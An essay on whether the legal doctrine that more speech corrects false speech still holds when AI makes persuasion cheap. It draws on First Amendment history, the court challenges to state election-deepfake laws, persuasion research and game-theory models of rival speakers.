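# Can more speech still correct false speech when machines can persuade cheaply and at scale?

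## The legal remedy and the factual claims it depends on

Counterspeech is speech that answers other speech, such as a correction, a rebuttal, a fact-check or ridicule. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and the US Supreme Court has long read those words to mean that the normal remedy for a false or harmful statement is more speech, not a ban. This principle, called the counterspeech remedy, rests on the marketplace of ideas, a theory that open competition between claims tends to bring out the truth.

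The people who developed the theory that more speech corrects false speech were thinking of pamphlets, leaflets and public meetings. Language models, AI systems that write and converse, now let one person produce persuasive text for thousands of readers at little cost. Whether more speech is still the right remedy depends partly on values and partly on factual claims about speakers, audiences and time. Researchers can test these claims, and the original texts show fairly clearly which ones their writers assumed.

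### Milton and Mill

In 1643 the English Parliament passed a law that required a licence for printing. Solomon's *History Speaks* recounts that the poet John Milton appealed to Parliament a year later to reconsider it. In *Areopagitica*, Milton pictured Truth and Falsehood wrestling and asked, "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?"

Milton's confidence in truth had a religious basis, since he thought Truth strong "next to the Almighty". He opposed requiring approval before printing, but he recommended fire and the executioner for unregistered books that turned out mischievous and libellous, and he would not tolerate Catholicism. He also conceded, in a passage his admirers seldom repeat, that to eyes dimmed by prejudice and custom, truth at first looks "more unsightly and unplausible than many errors". If that is right, truth needs time and a patient audience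 to prevail.

Two centuries later, Mill gave the argument a secular form in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that silencing an opinion does harm whether the opinion is true or false, and that whoever silences it assumes he cannot be mistaken. If the opinion is true, people lose the chance to exchange error for truth, and if it is false, they lose the livelier grasp of the truth that comes from its "collision with error".

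Mill wrote that on any matter that is not self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging. He trusted that people can correct their errors through experience and discussion together, but only if someone presents them with the facts and arguments. He also expected wrong opinions to yield "gradually". His argument is about how a society improves its beliefs over years or generations, so it offers little reassurance about a lie that only has to be believed for a few days.

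### Holmes and Brandeis

The American version began with Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1919 dissent in *Abrams v. United States*, reproduced by Teaching American History. In August 1918, Jacob Abrams and four other Russian-born radicals printed about 5,000 leaflets in New York and threw some of them from a window. The leaflets attacked the sending of American troops to Russia and called for a general strike. The Supreme Court upheld the five defendants' convictions. Holmes wrote that people reach the good they want by "free trade in ideas", and that the best test of truth is an idea's power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". He called this theory an experiment and allowed an exception for emergencies in which it is immediately dangerous to leave the correction of bad advice to time.

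Two details of the dissent matter more now than they did then. Holmes thought that nobody could see an immediate danger in "a silly leaflet by an unknown man", so he was partly arguing that this particular speech was weak. He also said that he was speaking only of opinions and exhortations, so he did not claim that the market sorts true statements of fact from false ones.

In *The Marketplace of Ideas at the Anocratic Fork* (2026), the legal scholar Connor Grosshanten finds few signs that anyone meant the marketplace metaphor to cover matters of fact, and he objects that popularity is no evidence of accuracy. Holmes's sentence makes it easy to confuse the two. If acceptance is what makes an idea true, then truth wins by definition, so the claim that truth wins can be tested only if truth and acceptance are different things.

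Justice Louis Brandeis supplied the working rule in 1927, in *Whitney v. California*. California had convicted Charlotte Anita Whitney for helping to organise the Communist Labor Party of California. Brandeis accepted the result but wrote a separate opinion, which Holmes joined. In Teaching American History's text of the case, he wrote that if "there be time to expose through discussion the falsehood and fallacies", the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence". He held that only an emergency justifies repression, meaning a serious harm so close that it may occur before there is opportunity for full discussion. The American Institute in Taiwan's *Introduction to the Court Opinion on the Whitney v. California Case* describes this as a "time to answer" test.

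A court applying the test asks whether people had an opportunity to discuss the matter, and need not ask whether discussion changed anyone's mind. Brandeis also claimed that discussion gives "ordinarily adequate protection" against harmful doctrine, but he tied that claim to civic effort, calling public discussion a political duty and an inert people the greatest menace to freedom. According to the National Constitution Center, the Court turned his concurrence into settled doctrine in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Under that doctrine, the government generally may not restrict speech unless the speech is intended to cause immediate lawless action and is likely to do so.

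### Three views of one lie

Holmes and Brandeis wrote about political doctrine, but in 2012 the Court considered a plain factual lie. Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a water district board in Claremont, California, had introduced himself at a public meeting as a retired marine who held the Congressional Medal of Honor. Both claims were false. The Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made it a crime to falsely claim a military medal, with up to a year in prison if the lie concerned the Medal of Honor. Six of the nine justices voted to strike down the Act, but they split four to two on the reasons, and the case's three opinions differ on whether replying to a lie corrects it.

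Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for a four-justice plurality in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that "the remedy for speech that is false is speech that is true". He thought the case proved this. People had taken Alvarez for a phony even before the FBI investigated, and once the lie became public, strangers ridiculed him online, newspapers covered the story and a fellow board member called on him to resign. The government objected that many false claims would go unchallenged. Kennedy answered that it had offered no support for this, and that it would also have to show that unchallenged claims damage the public's view of military honours. On this reasoning, a court presumes that true speech corrects false speech unless the government proves otherwise.

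The Alvarez episode is weak evidence about how well reply works in general. The facts were checkable, the liar was a local official with colleagues and a local press, and nothing irreversible depended on the answer. Kennedy also relied on a brief that listed many exposed impostors, a sample that includes only liars who were caught. He quoted Brandeis's sentence with its "if", but didn't need to dwell on the condition because there was plenty of time to reply.

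Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for himself and one other justice, made a weaker claim. He thought that in politics more accurate information "will normally counteract the lie", and that a public register of awards would help opponents expose impostors. But he wanted these remedies combined with a narrower criminal statute, for example one limited to lies that cause specific harm. He worried mainly that fear of prosecution may silence people who are careless or unsure of their memories, and that officials may choose whom to prosecute for political reasons.

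Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting for three justices, thought replying to false claims would fail here. The Defense Department had reported that it could build a database only of certain top honours awarded since 2001. Without full records, some refutations would fail and some real heroes would face false accusations. Alito added that a steady stream of exposed impostors would make the public more sceptical of the whole system of awards. Kennedy did not consider this side effect of successful correction. Alito also cited a Library of Congress oral history project in which 24 of the 49 people who identified themselves as Medal of Honor recipients had not received it, and the online edition of *Who's Who*, where a third of the 333 top awards claimed could not be substantiated. These figures suggest that many false claims stood unanswered in respectable places, although people did eventually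 check and expose them.

Congress did roughly what Breyer had suggested. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Alvarez* records that a new Stolen Valor Act, signed a year later, covers only false claims made to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

### Where courts do not wait for a reply

The narrower Act resembles older laws against false speech, all of which coexist with the First Amendment. Under those laws, courts punish speakers or compensate the people they injure, rather than expecting injured people to rely on rebuttal alone.

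| Area | What a case typically requires | Why reply is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A false statement that harms a reputation; for public officials, also knowledge of its falsity or reckless disregard for the truth | Damage to a reputation tends to outlast the rebuttal |
| Fraud | A material misstatement that the victim relied on and that caused actual injury | The victim has acted before anyone answers |
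| Perjury | A material falsehood under oath | A court may rest a binding judgment on it |
| False advertising | A false or misleading commercial claim | The seller can check the claim more easily than the buyer can |

On defamation, Alito quoted *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), in which the Court said that counterspeech, "however persuasive or effective", cannot easily repair harm to a reputation. The law punishes perjury even though trials have highly organised counterspeech, with an opposing lawyer whose job is to cross-examine the witness and a jury that must listen. For advertising, the Court reasoned in a 1976 case about pharmacy prices that the profit motive keeps honest sellers advertising even under a threat of liability, so a rule against false claims deters little valuable speech.

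As Breyer observed, laws that punish false statements are nearly always limited to certain contexts or require proof, which confines them to lies likely to do specific harm. A false statement about public affairs, told to a million people, usually falls outside those limits. Each listener is harmed only slightly, and none can show an injury. Courts leave such statements to be answered with more speech.

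### A strong and a weak version

Two different claims can justify relying on more speech to correct false speech. The stronger is a prediction that true statements will tend to win when they compete with false ones. Milton asserts this in the passage where Truth and Falsehood grapple, and Kennedy's language comes close to it. The weaker claim is that reply, though it may often fail, is still safer than giving officials the power to decide what is true and punish people who say otherwise.

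The justices in *Alvarez* disagreed about the strong version but largely shared the weak one. Kennedy warned of a Ministry of Truth with an endless list of forbidden falsehoods. Alito, who would have upheld the Act, agreed that making the government "the arbiter of truth" is dangerous in history, science, religion and other matters of public concern, and Breyer endorsed that part of the dissent. They gave Mill's reasons and a more political one, that those with the power to decide what is true will use it against their opponents. Brandeis had earlier given the example of women burnt by men who feared witches.

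Evidence that lies often beat the truth would refute the strong version but not the weak one. The weak version still depends on a factual judgment about how often officials would err or abuse their power, weighed against the harm of lies that go uncorrected. If that harm grows a great deal, the comparison could change. Grosshanten argues that it already has, and that a doctrine concerned only with the state overlooks private parties and foreign governments. He points to "flooding", the deliberate release of so much material that it drowns out a disfavoured view. His examples are real, but they do not show that the American government would be a trustworthy referee. The weak version is also narrower than its defenders sometimes suggest. It counts against official suppression, but not against a public database of medal winners, a warning label that a platform adds voluntarily, or a developer's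 decision to train a model to be accurate.

One can also defend free speech without claiming that more speech corrects false speech. Brandeis wrote that the founders valued liberty "both as an end and as a means", and Kennedy traced free speech to the inalienable rights of the person. On this view, people are entitled to speak even if their speech does no one any good. Other arguments concern the listener. Mill objected to deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the other side. Milton, according to Cambridge University Library, believed that people must reach truth through their own understanding instead of accepting it on authority. The philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn argued that voters in a democracy govern themselves and so need to hear whatever bears on their decisions.

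Speaker autonomy can support the remedy whatever the evidence shows. Listener autonomy supports it less reliably. A ban insults listeners by choosing for them, but a successful lie also takes a choice away from them, because they act on information that someone else has deliberately distorted. A defence based on listener autonomy therefore depends partly on whether listeners who have access to the reply can use it.

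### Four conditions

Suppose that on the Sunday before a Tuesday election, a post in a neighbourhood group falsely announces that the polling place at the local school has moved to a library across town. Four things have to happen for more speech to correct this.

The supply condition is that someone who knows the truth must notice the post and answer it. Brandeis had this in mind when he called discussion a duty. If the rumour travels by private message, the county clerk may never see it.

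The answer must then reach the people who saw the rumour, and do so before the polls close. This is the reach condition, which adds Brandeis's deadline to Mill's requirement that someone bring the facts before the mind. A correction posted on the county website does not meet this condition if only journalists read it.

The effect condition requires that people who see both messages end up closer to the truth than the rumour alone would have left them. In this case, that means they set out for the school. Some might instead decide they can't tell which message is true and stay at home, much as Alito feared that exposing impostors would discredit real medals.

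The corrected belief must also last at least until Tuesday. This condition fails for a voter who reads the correction on Sunday but by Tuesday remembers only the word "library".

Some invented numbers show how the conditions combine. Suppose 3,000 voters believe the rumour and the clerk answers it. The answer reaches 40% of them and convinces 70% of those it reaches, and 90% of the convinced still have it right on election day. That leaves 3,000 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 756 voters correctly informed, about a quarter of those misled. Convincing everyone the answer reached would raise the figure only to 1,080, because 60% of the believers never see it. Doubling the reach instead would raise it to 1,512. The calculation treats the stages as independent, which is optimistic, because the people who see a correction are probably not a random sample of those who believed the rumour.

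Grosshanten reaches a similar list in a different way. He identifies twelve assumptions behind the marketplace metaphor, four of them about counterspeech: that it is reliably effective, that it is available, that truth will prevail, and that true speech is as easy to deploy as false speech. The first is the effect condition. The second combines supply and reach, which are better kept separate because a good answer may exist but never reach its audience. He does not list durability separately. He concludes that counterspeech is "seldom effective", but his evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. He relies partly on a backfire effect, in which people believe an error more strongly after being corrected, and one of the studies he cites for it, by Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, did not find one.

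His third assumption, that truth will prevail, concerns the truth advantage, meaning the extra persuasive force, if any, of a true case over a false one argued with equal skill. This is easy to confuse with the effect condition. Suppose a voter at first thinks there is a 30% chance that the polling place has moved, and a false rumour raises this to 50%. A reply of equal force brings it back to 30%, so the reply has worked even though truth had no advantage. If truth did have an advantage, the reply might lower the voter's estimate to 20%.

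Without one, the outcome depends on how many messages each side can deliver, and so on what they cost. This is the point of Grosshanten's fourth assumption. He cites an internet adage, Brandolini's law, according to which refuting nonsense takes ten times as much effort as producing it. The adage is a joke, though much experience supports it, and the ten is not a measurement. Economists have built formal models of the gap it describes, which is called the production-refutation asymmetry.

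### Language models and the measurement of persuasion

A language model is a computer program that developers train on very large amounts of text, first to predict what comes next and then to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A chatbot, which is a product built on a language model, can write a different message for every reader and keep arguing as long as the reader replies, at a small fraction of what a human writer would cost. It can write corrections as well as false rumours, so it reduces both of the efforts Brandolini compared, producing a falsehood and refuting it, though not necessarily by the same proportion.

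To measure how much a message changes people's opinions, researchers usually ask participants to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. They randomly assign some to read a message or talk with a chatbot, give the others nothing or something irrelevant, and ask again. If the first group then averages 58 and the second 50, the effect is 8 points. Many papers instead report effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 25 points, an effect of 8 points is 0.32 standard deviations. This allows comparison between studies that used different scales, but the same 8 points will look larger among people whose answers were closer together to begin with.

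An average shift of eight points could also mean either that everyone shifted by 8 or that one person in ten shifted by 80, and the difference may matter a great deal in an election. In most of these experiments, the researchers pay or ask participants to attend to a message that they might have scrolled past at home. Such a study can measure the effect condition well, and durability too if the researchers follow up some weeks later. It provides almost no evidence about supply or reach, because the experimenter has supplied the message and ensured that participants see it.

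## How courts and legal scholars apply the remedy to AI-made speech

Judges have had to assess supply and reach without waiting for experiments. Many American states now have laws against election deepfakes, which are realistic images or recordings, made or altered by computer, of people doing or saying things they never did. When someone challenges one of these laws, the judge often has to decide whether replying to deepfakes would protect voters well enough without the law. The opinions settle the legal question, at least for the parties, but on whether replies work, they mainly show what judges assume and what evidence the lawyers gave them.

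### The California cases

*Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), by Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, gives the background to the best-known case. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr. Reagan", published a fake campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then a candidate for president, with the word "parody" in its title. In it, an imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had about 80,000 followers on X, but the platform's owner, Elon Musk, shared the video the same day, and his post drew over 100 million views. Two days later California's governor, Gavin Newsom, replied on X that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal, and in September he signed two bills.

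The first, AB 2839, banned people from knowingly and with malice distributing "materially deceptive" election content, meaning digitally made or altered material that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. It covered content likely to harm a candidate's prospects or to undermine confidence in a result. The ban began 120 days before an election and, for some content, lasted until 60 days after it. Anyone who received the material could sue. Satire was exempt only if it carried a label in type no smaller than the largest other text on the screen. The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove such content when users reported it.

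Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed AB 2839. The video platform Rumble, the satirical news site Babylon Bee and X brought their own challenges, and the court combined the cases. Mendez blocked the law provisionally that October and permanently in August 2025.

Mendez applied strict scrutiny because AB 2839 singled out speech by its content. This test requires the state to prove that a law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it. Counterspeech counts as a less restrictive measure, so a state that bans false political speech must show that counterspeech would not be enough. Courts reasoned this way before generative AI. In Techdirt's *The First Amendment Gives You The Right To Lie, Even With AI*, journalism professors Chip Stewart and Jeremy Littau found that after *Alvarez*, lower courts struck down laws on false campaign speech in Ohio, Minnesota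 and Massachusetts, each time naming counterspeech as the least restrictive remedy.

In his first ruling, Mendez called counterspeech the "tried and true buffer and elixir", a phrase he took from an earlier court. He quoted Brandeis's sentence beginning "If there be time", then turned to the tradition of parody without considering how much time people have to answer a deepfake.

Judge Mendez had more evidence when he issued the final ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). California's expert said that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert answered that two "scalable solutions" were already in use on X: Community Notes, which lets volunteers attach corrections to posts, and Grok, a chatbot that users can ask about what they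 see there. Mendez concluded that California had offered no substantial evidence that less restrictive measures were unworkable or ineffective.

The finding that a tool is scalable and in use bears only on the supply condition. It does not establish how many of the people who saw a fake also see the note, how soon they see it, or whether they believe it. Mendez did not need to establish those things, because the burden was on California. Under Supreme Court precedent, the state had to show that the alternatives "would fail", so a judge who is unsure must rule against the ban. Mendez also decided the case without a trial and treated California's expert unevenly, relying on the expert's declaration to find that deepfakes can influence voters but setting aside its statement that replies come too late.

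Both tools also belong to companies that Musk controls. He had given the Harris video most of its audience, and X was a plaintiff in the joined litigation. Although the expert's evidence may still be correct, a private company can change or withdraw the reply the court counted on, and the company's owner may be the person spreading the claim that needs an answer.

Mendez suggested that California could use narrower laws to punish false speech that actually causes voter interference or intimidation, or demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting. The second group would include the rumour about a moved polling place, which does its damage before a reply can reach voters.

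In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), Mendez held that Section 230 overrides the state law. Section 230 is a 1996 federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Mendez did not rule on the free speech claims, so the judgment is not evidence about whether replying to false speech works.

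The California order on AB 2839 protects only the named plaintiffs from enforcement, and the one on AB 2655 protects only X and Rumble. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides' appeal briefs concern AB 2655. As of August 2026, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the case page kept by Kohls's lawyers, listed no decision on the appeal.

### Hawaii, Minnesota and Montana

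Hawaii banned people from recklessly distributing deceptive digital media that risked harming a candidate or changing how people vote. The Babylon Bee and a Hawaii resident who makes AI images of the governor challenged the law, and in January 2026 a federal judge found that it failed strict scrutiny.

The experts also disagreed about counterspeech. Hawaii's expert said that deepfakes are highly realistic and spread too quickly for a later reply to catch up. The plaintiffs' expert replied that people say the same of written misinformation, and that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces both engagement with false posts and their spread. The judge acknowledged the conflict but still found targeted counterspeech a viable alternative. The experts were closer on voter education. Hawaii's expert accepted that media literacy makes people less likely to believe deepfakes, and objected mainly that teaching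 it takes more resources than a ban. The judge answered that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency.

The evidence in Hawaii was better than in California because it concerned an outcome, not only the existence of a tool. But slowing a post's spread protects people who have not yet seen it without correcting the beliefs of those who have. And if written misinformation is as hard to answer as a deepfake, then deepfakes are not a special case, but replies may still fail against both.

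Minnesota's 2023 ban on political deepfakes remains in force, and no court has yet ruled on whether counter-speech would be enough instead. Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator, sued in September 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026), a federal appeals court ruled in February 2026 that the state could keep enforcing the ban while the case proceeds, because Franson had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction. X sued separately. Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* reports that in December 2025 a judge denied X's request for an early ruling in its favor because X had not shown that the law could harm it.

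A 2025 Montana law restricts deceptive AI content in the 60 days before an election. Dan Bartel, a former legislator, sent out printed campaign mailers that showed three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons, as KTVQ describes in *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). His political committee faced three official complaints and challenged the law. Just before the hearing in August 2026, the state's election regulator decided that the mailers were satire and that all three complaints would be dropped, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). In September, federal judge Susan Watters found that the law violates the First Amendment, as Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

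In a July brief, Bartel's lawyers had cited the earlier California and Hawaii decisions to argue that less restrictive measures can deal with political misinformation (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, 2026). Lawyers normally cite precedent this way, but here it means using one judge's reading of thin evidence to support the next case, where the facts may differ. Nobody can attach a Community Note to a flyer in a letterbox, for example, so anyone correcting it would have to print and post a second flyer or hope that the local paper covers the first.

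Most of these challengers were also satirists or people whose work the authorities came to accept as satire. Some viewers believed the California plaintiffs' videos were real, as Mendez noted in the order, but a labelled joke is much easier to defend as free speech than a forgery meant to deceive. So these rulings give little guidance on how a court would treat a careful liar who releases a fake recording two days before a vote.

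### The case for relying on reply

*Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), filed in the AB 2655 appeal, is the fullest defence of applying the remedy to AI-made speech. FIRE, a free speech organisation, and TechFreedom, a technology think tank, first recount how authorities feared the printing press, how a critic in the 1850s called the telegraph "too fast for the truth", and how people later worried that radio and television would manipulate voters. They argue that the United States responded each time by protecting speech in the new medium under the old principles.

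The history is a good reason to distrust alarm in itself, but it is a weaker basis for prediction because the earlier inventions mostly made it easier to copy or carry messages people had composed. A language model also makes messages easier to compose, and it can generate replies to objections.

FIRE and TechFreedom also write that no evidence suggests deepfakes have meaningfully affected American elections. They cite, among other work, an essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that examined 78 election deepfakes, and a review which found that misinformation and political advertisements persuade people only slightly. The works they cite on both points date from 2023 and 2024, so they cover earlier and weaker systems. Replies are political messages too, so a finding that such messages rarely change minds supports the claim that a ban is unnecessary better than the claim that counterspeech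 works.

The judges' argument about official error is stronger. AB 2655 would have made platforms remove a video in which a synthetic candidate accurately reads the real candidate's own written words. When Mendez asked California's lawyer whether the Harris video that prompted the legislation would violate AB 2839, the lawyer took no position. The Hawaii judge observed that a candidate is unlikely to sue over a fake that helps him, so a law that looks neutral would in practice punish only hostile speech. These are reasons to accept the weak version of the remedy.

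The two groups also call the state's wish to protect voters from falsehood "patronizing and paternalistic". They say citizens have the right and the duty to judge political claims for themselves.

Finally, they argue that if the internet carries false information farther and faster, "the same must be equally so for corrective responses". They infer this from the network's capacity, but whether a correction travels as fast as a lie also depends on whether people pass it on and whether the platform shows it to the same users. As evidence that counterspeech already works, they cite an article on a study in which "inoculation", or preparing people beforehand, helped participants spot deepfakes. The result is encouraging, but the study didn't test whether replying to false speech corrects it.

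In *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*, Lyons (2025) praises Mendez for crediting Community Notes and Grok. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, he argues that private, market-driven tools are constitutionally safer than giving the state power to police truth. He is probably right about the constitutional risk, but for the separate claim that the tools work, he relies on the court, which relied on one expert.

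### The case against relying on it

Stewart and Littau expect courts to find most deepfake laws unconstitutional, apart from labelling rules, but they also question whether true speech can still check a "torrent of synthetic content" that may drown it out by volume. They argue that the marketplace of ideas worked as well as it did partly because distribution was scarce and established newsrooms decided what most people heard. On this account, the remedy depended on institutions that are not part of the legal doctrine.

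Littau developed the point in an interview for First Amendment Watch, *Does the First Amendment Protect Political Deepfakes?* He said the United States had lost 2,500 newspapers since 2005, and he expected the most damage in small races, where voters depend on a local outlet to investigate a fake. Stewart was less pessimistic. He noted that candidates who believe an advertisement has defamed them often sue and hold a press conference, and the publicity helps to debunk the claim even if the lawsuit fails. Both can be right, because a presidential candidate can command attention within hours, while a candidate for a county office may have no local reporter to call. A governor replied on Harris's behalf within two days, though there is no sign that his post reached anything like 100 million people.

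False speech is also harder to counter when there is a lot of it and no identifiable speaker. In *Alvarez*, reply worked partly by shaming the liar. An operator running thousands of automated accounts has no reputation at stake and can replace any account that other users expose. Littau described campaigns that use such accounts to push material into trending topics, where many people take it for the truth. Each false post may be easy to answer, but people have to keep replying for as long as the software keeps posting.

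Foreign campaigns have the same advantages, and they are also hard to stop with a ban. As Stewart pointed out, a state law does little against a defendant who is abroad, anonymous or penniless. Counterspeech and bans may both fail against a foreign government, so the failure of counterspeech there is a weak argument for a ban. It is a better argument for measures that depend on neither, such as platforms removing networks of fake accounts.

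A newer worry is that the power to correct falsehoods could become concentrated in a few companies. Holmes and Brandeis imagined many speakers answering one another, with none able to decide the outcome alone. If millions of people ask the same chatbot whether a video is genuine, one company's system answers them all. This may correct falsehoods faster than any earlier method, but a mistake, or an answer shaped by the owner's interests, also reaches everyone who asked. Lyons welcomes private tools because they keep the state from deciding what is true, but they could leave that decision to a handful of firms, which the First Amendment does not restrain.

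Littau added a concern similar to Alito's about exposed impostors. People who see enough fakes and warnings about fakes may stop trusting anything they see. A correction could then discredit a false video without making viewers more willing to believe a real one.

### Whether AI output is speech at all

In the deepfake cases, a person chose the message and used AI to produce it. Mendez treated the technology as a new medium, like video games or social media feeds, so he did not need to ask whether a machine's own words have constitutional protection. That question becomes hard when a chatbot answers a user, because no person chose the words.

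The legal scholar Peter Salib argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that when an AI system answers a user's question, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The system has no rights, its developer built it to produce almost any message rather than to express a particular one, and the user did not write the answer. Salib would keep some weaker protection, because people use these systems to inform themselves.

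The opposing view is based on the rights of listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans who would receive the mail, so it did not need to find that a foreign government had a right to free speech. On this view, if readers have a right to receive a pamphlet from a sender with no First Amendment rights, they also have a right to receive text from a machine.

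Courts could accept either side's view without settling whether replies correct false speech. If Salib is right, legislators may regulate chatbots more freely, but they still need to know whether false output misleads people for long or whether corrections catch up with it. They would also gain more power over Grok's answers, including the accurate ones that Mendez had counted among the reasons a ban was unnecessary. If output has full protection, strict scrutiny applies, and the judge must again ask whether a less restrictive measure would work. The legal status of the output determines who has to prove what, but it doesn't change how a false answer read on Sunday affects someone who votes on Tuesday.

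The distinction is also hard to apply. A person who copies a chatbot's answer into a post is engaging in ordinary speech, much as Kohls was when he published a synthetic voice. A rule limited to raw AI output would not cover most of the campaign material that reaches voters through other people.

### Facts and values in the dispute

Researchers can test much of what the two sides disagree about, including whether replies to a fake meet the reach and effect conditions and whether a county race differs from a presidential one. They could also partly measure the danger of official error by collecting every complaint under these laws and counting how many concerned satire or accurate statements. In the Montana dispute, the regulator admitted that all three did, though three complaints about one sender's mailers are a tiny sample.

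People would still disagree about other parts even with perfect data. If a study found that notes reach and convince 40% of the people a fake has misled, a judge would still have to decide whether that is enough to make a ban unnecessary, and Mendez set no threshold. Making the state prove its case reflects a judgment that wrongful censorship is worse than uncorrected lies, and someone who ranks those harms the other way would place the burden of proof elsewhere. An experiment also can't show whether shielding voters from a forgery insults them.

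The two sides are closer on timing than their rhetoric suggests. FIRE and TechFreedom accept that counterspeech is less effective near an election, and they quote a court's concern about an "eleventh-hour" smear that a candidate cannot answer, but they object that a 120-day ban is far too long. Stewart and Littau list a 30-day window in Texas and 90 days in Minnesota and Michigan, and Montana's is 60. This spread suggests that legislators were guessing. Researchers can measure how long a reply takes to reach most of the people who saw a fake, and a legislature that knew the answer could justify a much shorter ban.

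## What theory says about rival speakers and the cost of refutation

Judges who treat counterspeech as a workable alternative to a ban assume that people with opposing interests will expose one another's falsehoods. Economists have studied when this happens using game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do. In their models, rival speakers can bring out the truth even if none of them cares about it, but only when they cannot lie or would lose a lot by lying. A cruder calculation, comparing what it takes to make a false claim with what it takes to refute one, gives an idea of how many claims will be answered at all.

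### Speakers who can hide evidence but not forge it

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts examined the common belief that competition among interested parties brings out all the relevant information. The parties in their model want to influence a decision maker. They can withhold what they know, but they can't make things up, because the decision maker can verify anything they disclose.

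Suppose a town is about to vote on replacing a bridge. An engineer has graded the bridge from 1 (sound) to 4 (dangerous) in a signed report that nobody can alter. A builder who hopes to win the contract has a copy and wants voters to think the grade is as high as possible. The voters at first think all four grades are equally likely, so their estimate is 2.5.

If voters expected the builder to stay silent whatever the grade, they would learn nothing from silence and would keep their estimate of 2.5. But a builder whose report shows a 3 or a 4 would then do better by publishing it. Voters who hear nothing should conclude that the grade is 1 or 2, and lower their estimate to 1.5. A builder with a 2 then also gains by publishing. Only a builder with a 1 would stay silent, so voters can infer the grade from silence as surely as from the report. Economists call this process unravelling.

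It required no competition, but voters had to know that the report existed, that the builder had it and what the builder wanted, and they had to treat silence as a sign that the bridge was sound. Credulous voters would draw no conclusion from silence, so if the bridge was grade 1, the builder could say nothing and leave them expecting a grade of 2.5.

Now suppose a taxpayers' association also has the report and wants voters to think the grade is low. The builder publishes a grade of 3 or 4, and the association publishes a grade of 1 or 2. Even credulous voters learn the truth, because any wrong estimate hurts one of the two parties, and that party has the evidence to correct it. Milgrom and Roberts found that when interests are opposed enough, the decision maker needs less prior knowledge and less strategic skill. People who propose having AI systems debate before a human judge hope for a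 similar effect.

The number of speakers matters less than their interests. If the second party were a steel supplier who also wanted a new bridge, neither party would publish a 1, and credulous voters would stay misled. Milgrom and Roberts therefore concluded that competition is not generally enough when the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed.

In 2017, the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica analysed speakers who do not yet know the truth and choose what to investigate, with the results becoming public. They found that competition can increase or reduce the information people get. But if each speaker, acting alone, can add whatever information the others have left out, competition never leaves people with less than collusion would. In the bridge example, if the builder commissioned a study of the railings, the association could add what was missing by sending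 its own engineer to inspect the foundations, unless only the builder had access to the site. Access to records and places can therefore matter as much to counterspeech as the freedom to speak.

A laboratory experiment, *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), partly supports the theory. When a second sender joined the first, the two together revealed more information and the receiver earned more. But they did not reveal everything, although the theory had predicted they would.

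### When forgery is cheap

Suppose instead that the builder and the association can each produce, at no cost, a fake engineer's report that voters cannot tell from a real one. Whatever the true grade, the builder now publishes a 4 and the association publishes a 1. Voters see the same two reports every time, so they learn nothing and still estimate the grade at 2.5. Even if the bridge really is a 4, voters cannot tell that the builder's report is accurate.

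*Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) models two fully informed senders with conflicting interests who report to a decision maker. A lie costs the sender more the further it departs from the truth. The decision maker would learn nothing if lying had no cost and everything if it were impossible. When lying is possible but costly, and she interprets reports in a reasonable way, each sender sometimes tells the truth and otherwise exaggerates. She sometimes learns the exact truth and sometimes makes the wrong choice.

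The cost of lying helps voters because it makes some lies not worth telling. Suppose, with invented figures, that winning the vote is worth $10,000 to the builder and each grade of exaggeration costs $4,000. Passing off a 1 as a 4 would cost $12,000, more than the prize, so voters who see a 4 can at least rule out a 1. If the cost falls to $40 a grade, the same lie costs $120, and voters who see a 4 can no longer rule out any grade. Vaccari also found that when lying becomes more expensive for one sender, the other reveals more too, so a penalty on only one side can make both more informative.

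He counts two kinds of cost, the effort of misrepresenting something and the expected loss of reputation, credibility and influence. AI reduces the first. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, lists a December 2026 result in *Our latest work*. US adults could identify AI-generated images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. So forging a photograph that people judge by eye takes almost no effort. Forging a document is still difficult when voters can compare it with the county's own copy. The risk to reputation still restrains newspapers and well-known candidates, but not people using disposable accounts.

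### Why a free market need not favour truth

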